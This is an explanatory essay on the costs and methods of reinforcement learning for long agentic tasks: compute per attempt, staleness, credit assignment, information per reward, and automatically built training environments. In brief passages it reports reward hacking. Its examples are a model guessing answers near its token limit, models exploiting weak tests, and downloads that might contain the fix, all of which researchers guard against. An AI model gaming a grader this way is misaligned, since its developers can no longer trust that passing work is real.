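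The token price is debatable too. Erdil and colleagues defend xAI's public price for generated text as the true cost, since a laboratory that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell the text they could generate. That is right only if customers would have bought the extra text. The estimate also applies this price to the whole transcript, which overstates the cost because part of a transcript normally consists of tool results, which are cheaper to process. It also leaves out the cost of rereading, an error in the opposite direction.

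An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a lower figure of $10 to $1,000 of computing per task, assuming 100 to 1,000 long attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. In a forum reply, the essay's author agreed with Mechanize about the direction but thought it had overstated future spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. He expected companies to train on many smaller tasks as well, and thought public token prices could easily be three times the companies' own computing costs. He accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks, which another participant said often run to millions of tokens.

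One reader of the essay objected that even $1,000 was too low, because a training run might have 100 updates with 100 attempts in each, for a total of 10,000 attempts. But a run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks, so this doesn't show that each task needs 10,000.

### What attempts cost in 2026

Measurements of training time and compute are now available, mostly from researchers who train open models. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger of their two models, to operate office programs and copied websites. The training run made 1,000 updates, each based on 16 scored attempts at each of 128 tasks, for a total of about 2 million attempts. It used 512 Nvidia H200 chips for about five days, or about 61,000 chip-hours, which is roughly 0.03 chip-hours per attempt.

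*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) prices Nvidia's less powerful H20 at $2 an hour. At an assumed $3 an hour for the H200, the whole run cost about $184,000, or 9 cents per scored attempt. The 2,000 virtual machines the model worked in would add about a cent per attempt, at an assumed 10 cents per machine-hour. The run used 10,858 tasks, so the model made about 190 scored attempts at each, or about $17 of computing per task. That is near the bottom of the $10 to $1,000 range and less than 1% of Mechanize's $2,400.

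These jobs were fairly short, though. In one, the model had to write a spreadsheet formula that pads employee numbers with zeros. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes training on software repairs, where the median attempt was 29,000 tokens long and 1% were longer than about 108,000. At $15 per million tokens, the median attempt would cost 44 cents. But the system stopped any attempt that reached 131,072 tokens, so these lengths partly reflect the researchers' budget.

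Researchers who use the best commercial models pay retail prices. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how models recover from mistakes during long office tasks, 184 attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 cost about $260 to run, or $1.41 each. Grading them with an AI judge cost another $120, or 65 cents each.

All of these figures are well below $7.50, which now looks too high for a typical attempt but may still be too low for the longest ones. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task in one set of tests. That total includes the tokens o3 read as well as those it wrote, so the $15 price doesn't apply to all of them. Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the price of reaching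 a given level of ability falls rapidly.

### The gap per graded attempt

The earlier identity, T/n + G + J, shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a rater compares two replies of 500 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, the replies cost 1.5 cents to generate, and the rater costs about $1. Now suppose the laboratory pays $1,000 for a long task with an automatic grader and uses it for 320 attempts. Each attempt then costs $10.63, of which $3.13 is its share of the task's price and $7.50 is computing.

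The long attempt costs about ten times as much as the comparison, although the task cost a thousand times as much. The gap shrinks because 320 attempts share one task, while a comparison needs a new judgement each time. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Long attempt | Short reply or comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.63 | $1.02 | 10 |
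| Attempt of 29,000 tokens | $3.56 | $1.02 | 3.5 |
| Attempt of 2 million tokens | $33.13 | $1.02 | 33 |
| Task used for only 16 attempts | $70.00 | $1.02 | 69 |
| Expert rater at $10 | $10.63 | $10.02 | 1 |
| Reward model at 7 cents per reply | $10.63 | $0.08 | about 140 |

The number of attempts per task is especially uncertain. Mechanize assumed 64 per training run, but Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) say in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, a SemiAnalysis report on training experiments, that 8 or 16 is usual and 64 is for difficult work such as writing low-level code for chips. With 16 attempts in each of five runs, the computing for a task costs $600 instead of $2,400, but the total cost per attempt rises to $20 because fewer attempts share the $1,000.

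Laboratories also discard attempts. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the system started more attempts than it needed and, once it had enough, dropped the unfinished or faulty ones, which made up 60% of the total. If each discarded attempt had used as much compute as a finished one, the compute needed per attempt used in training would have been two and a half times as high. The true increase was probably smaller, because many of the discarded attempts stopped early.

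The bottom row of the table matters most for how laboratories train models, because reinforcement learning on human preferences mostly uses reward-model scores. A long attempt costs over a hundred times as much as one of those scores, even when the cost of the task is shared across attempts.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

A laboratory with enough money can run 64 attempts side by side, but it still has to wait for the slowest. More chips don't help much with a single attempt, because the model can't choose its next step until it has seen the result of the last one. Lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026) also describe a model's written reasoning as inherently serial.

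The delay matters because training happens in successive updates, each of which is supposed to use attempts by the latest version of the model. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on research tasks that can take more than 12 hours. If every update waits 12 hours, 100 updates take 1,200 hours, or 50 days. If the attempts are short replies that take ten seconds to write, the writing for 100 updates takes about 17 minutes, and a reward model can score the replies almost at once.

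Human comparisons also take time to collect. In Lambert's example of a small contract, deliveries run for six weeks, almost as long as those 50 days. But a laboratory can use the reward model trained on those comparisons for many updates, whereas each new version of the model being trained has to make its own long attempts.

Most published runs involve much shorter waits. An update took 22.4 minutes on average in the repair training that *FlashNext-RL* describes, and about 7 minutes in the run by Wang and colleagues. These averages don't show how long the slowest attempts take. In another of the SemiAnalysis experiments, one attempt at a software task took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. If attempts and updates had strictly alternated, the rest of the batch would have had to wait for it.

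Waiting also wastes money, because the chips cost the same when idle. In tests with a small model on eight chips, *ReFlow* (2026) found that the chips could be idle for up to 60% of each training cycle.

### Learning from an older model's attempts

The usual remedy is asynchronous training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one such system, in which one group of chips generates attempts continuously while another trains on whichever attempts have finished. A slow attempt therefore does not hold up the rest.

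The drawback is that some of the attempts come from an older version of the model. Engineers call this staleness and measure it in updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides it into the updates that happen while the model is working on an attempt and those that happen while the finished attempt waits for the trainer. Roughly,

staleness = (time spent on the attempt + time spent waiting) / time between updates

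When the model is updated every 22.4 minutes, the first steps of a two-hour attempt come from a version that is at least five updates old by the time the attempt ends. For a 12-hour attempt, that version is 32 updates old.

Old attempts can mislead the model because they show which actions worked for an earlier version that behaved differently. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that staler attempts make training more fragile, especially in its later stages. Laboratories therefore limit how many updates old an attempt can be. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a computer-use model, allowed at most four, and two of the experiments by Chen and colleagues allowed 16. At 22.4 minutes per update, a 12-hour attempt would span about 32 updates and exceed both limits. The laboratory could update less often, but it would then have to wait for long attempts to finish.

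Rejecting a long attempt because its opening is out of date would waste hours of computing. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which the trainer ignores the tokens that are too old and learns from the rest. Another technique pauses a slow attempt and has a newer version of the model finish it. When Chen and colleagues tried this on software repairs, the newer version had to continue from the older version's half-finished edits, which it might never have made itself. Its reward then depended partly on the older version's choices. They suspect that this contributed to the experiment's low success rate.

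Asynchronous training also leaves some chips idle. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chips that update the model spent 30% to 74% of their time waiting, because the chips that generate attempts couldn't produce usable ones quickly enough. The laboratory could move more chips to generating attempts, but asynchrony doesn't reduce the amount of generation that training needs.

### Shorter pieces and longer limits in KLong

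KLong's designers reduced the work that long attempts require. They trained the model, which is open and has 106 billion parameters, mainly to reproduce machine-learning papers, the task that PaperBench tests. A full attempt is too long for the model's context window and takes more time than training allows.

The team first trained KLong to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude made thousands of long attempts, and the team kept the good ones and cut each into overlapping pieces short enough to fit in KLong's context window. Every piece began with the task and the part of the attempt in which Claude read the paper, so the goal was always in context, and continued with a later stretch of work. After this training, KLong worked for an average of 733 turns, up from 115, and for 8.9 hours, up from 1.5.

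The team then used reinforcement learning, with a time limit on each attempt that rose from two hours to four and then six. When time ran out, the system stopped the attempt and an AI judge scored whatever the model had produced. The team also split these attempts into pieces. If 100 updates were divided equally among the three limits, they would take about 17 days instead of 50.

A fixed limit created its own queue, because most attempts ended at the same moment and overloaded the judge while the other chips sat idle. The team then started the next attempts during judging and carried unfinished ones over to the next update.

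| Stage of training | PaperBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 38.63 | |
| Imitation of long attempts in pieces | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

The final score was about 11 points above that of Kimi K2 Thinking, the next-best open model in the comparison, which has roughly ten times as many parameters. Liu, Ma and colleagues credit the longer limits with helping the model cope with delayed rewards. But each stage also added training, so the scores don't separate the effect of a longer limit from that of more training.

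Almost three-quarters of KLong's total gain came from imitation. Imitation takes much less time and compute than waiting for a model to discover how to work for nine hours, but it requires another model that already can. KLong scored below its teacher, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.75. A laboratory trying to surpass every existing model has no such teacher for the hardest tasks.

The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over only weakly to other work. After this stage, KLong solved 314 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, up from 304, and 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7. Differences that small could be due to chance. On a set of security tasks, it went from 15 successes in 300 to 23. In 22 machine-learning competitions, it beat the median human entry or won a medal in six, up from five, but missed a bronze medal that it had won before.

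Staged limits also leave a gap in the model's training, because under a six-hour limit it never receives a reward for anything it would have done in the seventh hour.

### Making each attempt cheaper

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shortened what the model reads during training. They split each attempt at an online research task into chunks. At the start of a new chunk, the model keeps only the question, its original plan and its last few turns of reasoning, and loses the text of all the pages it has found. Training ran about twice as fast and produced nearly the same results as training on whole attempts. When people use the trained model, it has its full context again. The method suits research, where a few sentences of reasoning can summarise a web page, but it could be riskier for a repair that depends on the exact wording of an error message from 50 rounds earlier.

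Another approach keeps the whole text but has the model use only selected parts of it to generate each token. *Sparrow* (Zhou, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2026) used this technique, called sparse attention, to make generation 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model trained normally when it could use 4,096 earlier tokens at a time, but its training collapsed when the limit was 2,560. Most tokens were almost unaffected, but the few that came out differently were enough to ruin the training. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by letting the model use more of the text as an attempt grew longer.

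Faster generation shortens only part of each update. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which generation made up just over 70% of the cost. If generation takes 70% of the time and becomes 2.2 times as fast, the whole update is only 1.6 times as fast.

Models can also learn to take fewer steps. During training, Wang and colleagues' models began to combine predictable actions, such as typing text and pressing a key, without looking at the screen in between. This shortened their attempts by 33% to 45% with no loss of performance. The models still usually clicked one thing at a time, since a click can change the screen in ways that are hard to predict.

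None of these methods speeds up the tools. KLong took many turns early in an attempt, while it read the paper and wrote code, and far fewer later, while it waited for its experiments to run. An experiment that needs an hour of computing adds an hour to the attempt, however quickly the model writes.

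## Learning from a single score at the end of a task

A model may work on a repair for two hours and make 400 tool calls before the grader returns a single pass or fail. The training procedure must use that one result to determine which actions to make more likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as tasks get longer, because more actions share each score and fewer attempts succeed.

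### One score for 400 actions

Suppose the model finds the faulty function at call 30, wastes calls 50 to 110 reinstalling a library that already worked, and writes the correct fix at call 350. The tests pass, and the reward applies to every call, including the wasted ones. In a second attempt, the model finds the function just as quickly but writes a bad fix. The whole attempt scores zero, including the 30 calls that found the fault.

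Many published experiments on long tasks use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares attempts at the same task. It converts each attempt's reward into an "advantage", which is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If 2 of 64 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174, so each success gets an advantage of 5.57 and each failure gets −0.18. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful repair included a pointless reinstallation, training on it makes the reinstallation more likely along with the correct fix.

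Over many attempts, these errors partly cancel out. If the model reinstalls the library as often when it fails as when it succeeds, the increases and decreases in the probability of reinstalling balance. The correct fix appears mostly in attempts that pass, so it becomes more likely overall. But a group with only two successes gives a poor estimate of which actions are more common in successful attempts.

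Mistakes can also come well before their consequences. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, point out that a tool call can run normally and return a plausible result while relying on an assumption that ruins the attempt several turns later. They had a model read its own failed attempts and pick out the actions responsible. Of the actions it picked, 37% were in the first three turns, 45% were in turns four to eight, and the rest came later.

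### When every attempt fails

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail, because every reward then equals the group's average and every advantage is zero.

As calculated earlier, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of at least one success if the pass rate is 2%. That chance falls to only 6% if the pass rate is 0.1%. A laboratory would then need about 1,000 attempts for each success, which would cost $7,500 at $7.50 of computing per attempt. This is why practitioners avoid tasks with pass rates below 2% or 3%.

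A rare success has a large effect. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of 7.9, while each success gets 1 when half the attempts pass. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes how pass-or-fail rewards in general give the model no learning signal most of the time and an outsized signal the rest of the time. The paper also shows that these rewards don't move a model away from a wrong answer that it always gives.

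Low pass rates also make a lenient grader more harmful. If 1% of attempts are correct and the grader wrongly passes 1% of the others, almost half of the passing attempts are wrong. With the same grader, only about 1% of passing attempts would be wrong if half of all attempts were correct.

Even when averaged over many groups, updates are smaller for hard tasks. *LearnAlign* (2025) proves, for a simplified case with one correct answer, that the size of the average update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. That product is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate and about 0.01 at 1%, which makes the average update 25 times smaller. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which narrows the difference to about five times but also magnifies the noise from rare successes.

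Pass rates fall quickly with length if every step has to go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 100 steps in 0.6% of attempts and 200 steps in only 0.0035%, or about one attempt in 28,500. Fu and colleagues work out the effect on training for tasks with n intermediate results, each of which the model reaches with probability p:

signal-to-noise ratio of the update ∝ p^(n/2)

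This ratio improves only with the square root of the number of attempts averaged, so the number needed grows as 1/pⁿ. In one task that Fu and colleagues simulated, a single success took more than 12 million samples. Their simulated samples were cheap, but 12 million attempts at $7.50 each would cost $90 million.

Real repairs are more forgiving than this calculation suggests, because a model can notice a failing test and undo a bad edit.

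### How much information a pass or fail carries

Information theory gives a way to compare scores from different kinds of work. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The entropy of a pass/fail result is 1 bit at a 50% pass rate. It is about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, because the result is almost certain beforehand at those two rates.

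A preference comparison has only two outcomes as well, so it can't carry more than one bit either. In practice it carries less because raters make mistakes. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, found that two annotators agreed on 69% of comparisons of Reddit summaries and 70.1% of comparisons of helpful replies. Suppose two annotators agree 70% of the time, each picks the better reply with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Then

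q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7

so q is about 0.82, and each choice carries 1 − H(0.82), or about 0.3 bits, about which reply is better.

If both replies are 500 tokens long, the model writes about 3,200 tokens for each bit. For an attempt of 500,000 tokens with a 1% pass rate, the figure is about 6.2 million, nearly 2,000 times as many. The earlier estimates of $1.02 per comparison and $10.63 per long attempt also give a price per bit:

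| Graded work | Bits per grade | Tokens per bit | Price per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two 500-token replies | 0.31 | 3,200 | $3.27 |
| 500,000-token attempt, 50% pass rate | 1 | 500,000 | $10.63 |
| 500,000-token attempt, 10% pass rate | 0.47 | 1.1 million | $23 |
| 500,000-token attempt, 1% pass rate | 0.08 | 6.2 million | $132 |
| 500,000-token attempt, 0.1% pass rate | 0.01 | 44 million | $932 |
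| 29,000-token attempt, 50% pass rate | 1 | 29,000 | $3.56 |

A long attempt cost about ten times as much as a comparison. Per bit of information, it costs about three times as much at a 50% pass rate and 40 times as much at 1%. A task's difficulty therefore affects the cost per bit at least as much as its length does. A shorter attempt that passes half the time costs almost the same per bit as a comparison.

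These figures are illustrative. They assume that the automatic grader is perfect and that, before the rater chooses, either reply is equally likely to win. If a reward model could already predict most of the raters' choices, new comparisons would add less information. The calculation also counts all bits as equally useful, although knowing which reply a person preferred is different from knowing whether a program works.

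Reusing a reward model lowers the price per score but adds no human judgement. At this rate, the 92,000 comparisons in the experiment by Lee and colleagues would carry about 29,000 bits, no matter how many summaries the reward model later scored.

### The comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord's October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a token can teach an untrained model at most that much. Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits once the model predicts text fairly well.

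As a rough check, he estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, which can hold about 30 trillion bits, and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token.

A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a pass or fail grade receives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For long software tasks, Ord assumes at least a million tokens per attempt, so the model receives less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has cut the information a model can learn from each hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

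Low pass rates make the comparison worse for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 100,000. In pretraining, it sees the token and gains 16.6 bits. If it instead guessed and learned only whether it was right, it would gain about 0.0002 bits per guess. Reinforcement learning would be almost useless at this stage, and another kind of training would have to raise the pass rate first. How long that would take is uncertain, because the known scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, not its pass rate on a task.

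Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in his argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A grader can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Some information is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

The strongest reply rests on this last point. Pretraining teaches a model to predict every word, including many that have no bearing on whether a program runs, while a test result concerns only the outcome that the laboratory wants. A model that already knows Python, can use the tools and sometimes fixes the bug may need only a little information to do so more often, far less than it would need to learn a language from scratch.

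Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning differently. He thinks it can teach narrow skills in great depth, but that the scarcity of information will make models improve less on tasks outside the training set.

### What 40,000 bits can do

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much models can learn from a small amount of information. They trained three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to plan trips. Each model had to use six tools to look up flights, hotels and other details, then write an itinerary that met every requirement, such as the traveller's budget.

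At first the models almost never succeeded. The researchers had them imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model from DeepSeek, then trained them with GRPO on 1,000 new requests. They compared a pass-or-fail reward with one that gave partial credit for each requirement met.

| Model size | At the start | After imitation | Then pass-or-fail reward | Or partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
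| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

The models went through the 1,000 requests five times and made eight attempts at each request on every pass, for a total of 40,000 attempts. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, so the total was at most 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, about as much as two pages of plain text. That was enough to triple the largest model's success rate.

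Imitation made those bits available by raising the largest model's pass rate from 0.1% to 19.7%, which increased the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts from 0.8% to 83%. Once the models succeeded that often, partial credit changed the results by less than two percentage points. But the attempts they imitated averaged only nine tool calls, so the experiment doesn't show that a pass-or-fail reward would work as well for a repair that takes several hundred.

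Research on LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters, also suggests that reinforcement learning involves little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that training even a very small set worked as well as training the whole model. *sft v rl* (2025), a technical post, discusses John Schulman's estimate that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits. The added set in his example has 3 million parameters, which is ample room for that much information. According to the post, scoring every token would raise the limit in proportion to an attempt's length, so the scarcity comes from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

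### Rewarding intermediate results

Fu and colleagues' method, progressive point matching, gives a model credit for progress even if it never reaches the answer. It requires one worked solution for each task. A language model can extract the intermediate results from that solution, such as a lemma in a proof. During training, a judge reads each attempt in segments and counts how many of those results the model has reached by the end of each one:

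reward for a segment = results reached by its end − results reached by its start

Suppose an attempt has reached a total of 3, 5, 5 and 8 results by the end of its first, second, third and fourth segments. Each segment's reward is the number of results it adds, so the rewards are 3, 2, 0 and 3. The tokens in the third segment get no credit for results reached in other segments.

Partial credit for intermediate results can encourage a model to collect them even when it could have finished by a shorter route. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues give full marks to any attempt that reaches the final answer, even if it skipped some intermediate results.

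They tested the method with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length:

| Steps in the problem | Before training | Reward for the final answer only | Progressive point matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

The simpler reward did slightly better on the shortest problems. At 16 steps, it barely improved the model, while progressive point matching raised the model's success rate sevenfold. The researchers also tried rewarding each segment for being logically sound. A segment can be sound without bringing the answer closer, and this reward produced a success rate of only 7.5% at 16 steps.

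Progressive point matching had mixed results on competition mathematics. It scored 25.8% on the training problems, against 20.3% for ordinary GRPO, but 53.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where GRPO scored 56.0%. It beat every other tested method on a set of problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 trial attempts.

On those problems, the researchers found that limiting each training attempt to 4,000 tokens worked better than allowing 8,000. With 8,000, the model learned to guess an answer before it ran out of tokens. It never reached a correct answer within 4,000 tokens, so it could earn reward only by making progress.

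Judging adds little to the price of an attempt. If a judge reads a 500,000-token attempt in four segments and rereads all the earlier segments before each new one, it reads 1.25 million tokens. At an assumed $1 per million, that costs $1.25, compared with $7.50 to generate the attempt. The worked solution could cost much more. Fu and colleagues had Google's Gemini models write the solutions to the competition problems, but for a task that no model can do, the laboratory would have to pay an expert to write one. Fu and colleagues list among their limitations that they tested only small models and no long programming tasks.

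### Hints during an attempt

An environment can also help a model reach its first success. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) added suggested actions and fuller descriptions of the situation to the environment's replies during training. A suggested action might be to enter the laboratory to find the materials for an experiment, and a fuller description might include a note that part of a circuit still had no power. Suggested actions worked best early in training and early in an attempt, and fuller descriptions worked best later.

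The researchers tested this on simulated science experiments and on tasks that involve calling software functions, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After training, they removed the hints and compared the models with others trained without them. Across three training algorithms, the hints raised the average score by 2.82 percentage points, with gains ranging from 0.69 to 4.61.

With GRPO, every attempt in a group should get the same such hints. If some attempts get better ones, their higher scores may reflect the hints and not the model's choices. Yuan and colleagues found that performance rose steadily when the hints were the same across a group, but fluctuated sharply when they varied.

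The hints sometimes made models too willing to act. On requests that left out essential information, where the model should have asked a question, the score of one version of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 41% to 34%. The method also failed on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating simulated apps through code. Neither model earned any reward there, even with hints, so training had no successes to reinforce.

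### Corrections after a failure

The record of a failed attempt contains far more information than its score, including every error message and everything the model tried. In HINT-SD, the model reads this record, picks up to three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes advice on what it should have done at each. It then revisits each of these steps with the advice, which changes the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Training uses only these steps, and moves the model towards giving the new probabilities without seeing the advice.

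Yeo and colleagues compared this with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | HINT-SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 (calling software functions) | 25.9% | 31.6% | 41.9% |
| AppWorld | 6.0% | 7.5% | 18.5% |

The small gain from GRPO on AppWorld fits the earlier arithmetic. Before training, the model succeeded at least once in four attempts on only 14% of the test tasks. If the training tasks were similar, most groups of four attempts contained no success. HINT-SD could still learn from those groups because it uses failed attempts.

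The advice helped more when it was placed at the right step. When the researchers replayed failed BFCL attempts and inserted the advice just before the step it addressed, the success rate rose by 8.7 percentage points. Giving the same advice at the start of a new attempt added only 2.7 points. Correcting only a few steps also made training faster. Each update took 37 seconds, compared with 85 for a method that produced feedback on every turn.

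This only works if the model understands its own failures, and its diagnoses can be wrong. When Yeo and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, write the advice, the trained model's scores rose to 48.6% on BFCL and 20.8% on AppWorld, so it still failed most AppWorld attempts.

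## Automatic checks and machine-made tasks

Training on long tasks needs a grader that can score thousands or millions of attempts, far more than people could read. Developers started with mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with a known one, and moved on to code, software repositories and office work. The checks became harder to build at each step, and by 2026 language models were building many of them.

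### From answer keys to simulated offices

The Allen Institute for AI named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024), published that November. It kept the RLHF procedure, including the penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but replaced the reward model with a checking program:

reward = 10 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise

Of the about 30,000 training prompts, half were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum length. The settings for the 70-billion-parameter model allowed 400,000 attempts, or about 13 per prompt. At $1 per human judgement, grading them would have cost $400,000.

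The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems, while the larger model didn't improve on school problems at all. Adding a reward model's score to the automatic one made the results noisier. Even this simple check needed care, because models often ignored the required answer format. In tests on competition problems, a more flexible way of finding the answer in the text sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points.

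OpenAI trained o1, also from 2024, on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Barber and Denain credit o1 with starting the wave of reinforcement learning for capabilities.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it directly on automatic scores, without first training it to imitate examples. One score was for the result, based on matching a mathematical answer or running code against test cases, and another was for the format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. At three minutes per attempt, human graders would have needed about 266,000 hours, or about 130 years of full-time work for one person.

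The correctness score did not reward readable reasoning, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the finished product, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the 66,000 pairs of replies behind the helpfulness score. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In this final stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score rose by less than two points.

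DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. It reported no large improvement over its previous model in that area.

By 2026, several developers had automated the building of software environments. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one system that turns real bug reports and their fixes into executable tasks and another that creates tasks for a command-line terminal. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), better tools for installing software and running tests raised the success rate of automatic construction from 16.5% to 57.2%. Its developers produced over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. They warn that checking only whether the test command finished normally can accept an environment where the intended tests never ran.

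A working environment can also have weak tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using an agent to write deliberately incomplete or incorrect solutions, to find gaps in the tests that a model in training could exploit.

Office work was the next area of growth. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for work that is valuable and quantifiable, which describes many office tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, builders can combine copies of several products into one task. For example, a model coding a feature might get a Slack message halfway through requesting a change.

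*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) builds such combined tasks automatically. In one example, the model has to reserve a restaurant that suits a traveller's flight arrival time, hotel location and preferences. The simulated services need consistent data, since the task breaks if the booking site and the map give different addresses for the same hotel. CrossEnv plans the data together with a reference solution, runs the solution, and writes rules that check the tool outputs and the final records. It then tests whether the rules reject wrong values and missing steps.

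### A pipeline for software repairs

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the method and costs of a large pipeline called OpenSWE. The pipeline drew on GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It kept pull requests from Python projects with at least five stars from users, provided each request was linked to a written description of the problem and changed more than the tests. The pipeline processed about 572,000 pull requests.

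Several AI agents worked on each task. One read the project's documentation to learn how to install and test it. Another wrote the instructions for building a container, and a third wrote a script that ran the relevant tests, adding new ones where the originals left gaps. The system ran this script on the faulty code, where it had to fail, and on the corrected code, where it had to pass. A fourth agent then read the logs to check that the tests had run and that the script didn't contain a hard-coded result. If something had gone wrong, it sent the problem back to the agent responsible.

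With 64 machines, this took about two weeks and produced 45,320 working environments, about 8% of the pull requests. Construction cost $891,000, or $19.66 per environment.

Many of these environments were still poor training material. In one, the problem description specified a check of the full commit identifier, but the test accepted only the first seven characters, so a correct repair would fail. In another, the description included the file name and the exact text to change, which left almost nothing to work out.

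To filter out such cases, Fu, Wu and colleagues had an existing model, GLM-4.7, attempt every task four times, with up to 300 steps per attempt. They kept tasks that it solved once or twice. They also removed attempts that used a command for downloading newer code, since the download might contain the fix. This stage cost $576,000 and left about 9,000 environments and 13,000 successful attempts for training.

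The whole project cost about $1.47 million, or $163 per environment kept. That is about eight times the construction cost and close to the bottom of the $200 to $2,000 that laboratories pay per task, although the $163 also covers the successful attempts.

The researchers then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to imitate those attempts. For comparison, they trained the same models on SWE-rebench, an older collection that other researchers had also built automatically, and filtered it with the same four-attempt rule. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified:

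| Training data | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

Training on OpenSWE instead of the older data raised the smaller model's score by 12.2 points, but the larger model's by only 2.6. OpenSWE also had more than twice as many environments, so we can't tell whether the gains came from better tasks or more of them. And because the models learned by imitation, the result is little evidence of how well the environments would work for reinforcement learning.

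The filter also limits what models can learn from the pipeline. If GLM-4.7 solves a task 2% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. The pipeline therefore discards most tasks just beyond an existing model's ability, along with the broken ones.

### What a $4 environment contains

Some published prices are much lower. In the blog post *The Training Grounds*, Hanchung Lee (2026) reports that a system called AutoEnv generates environments for about $4 each. Lee concludes that cost is no longer the bottleneck.

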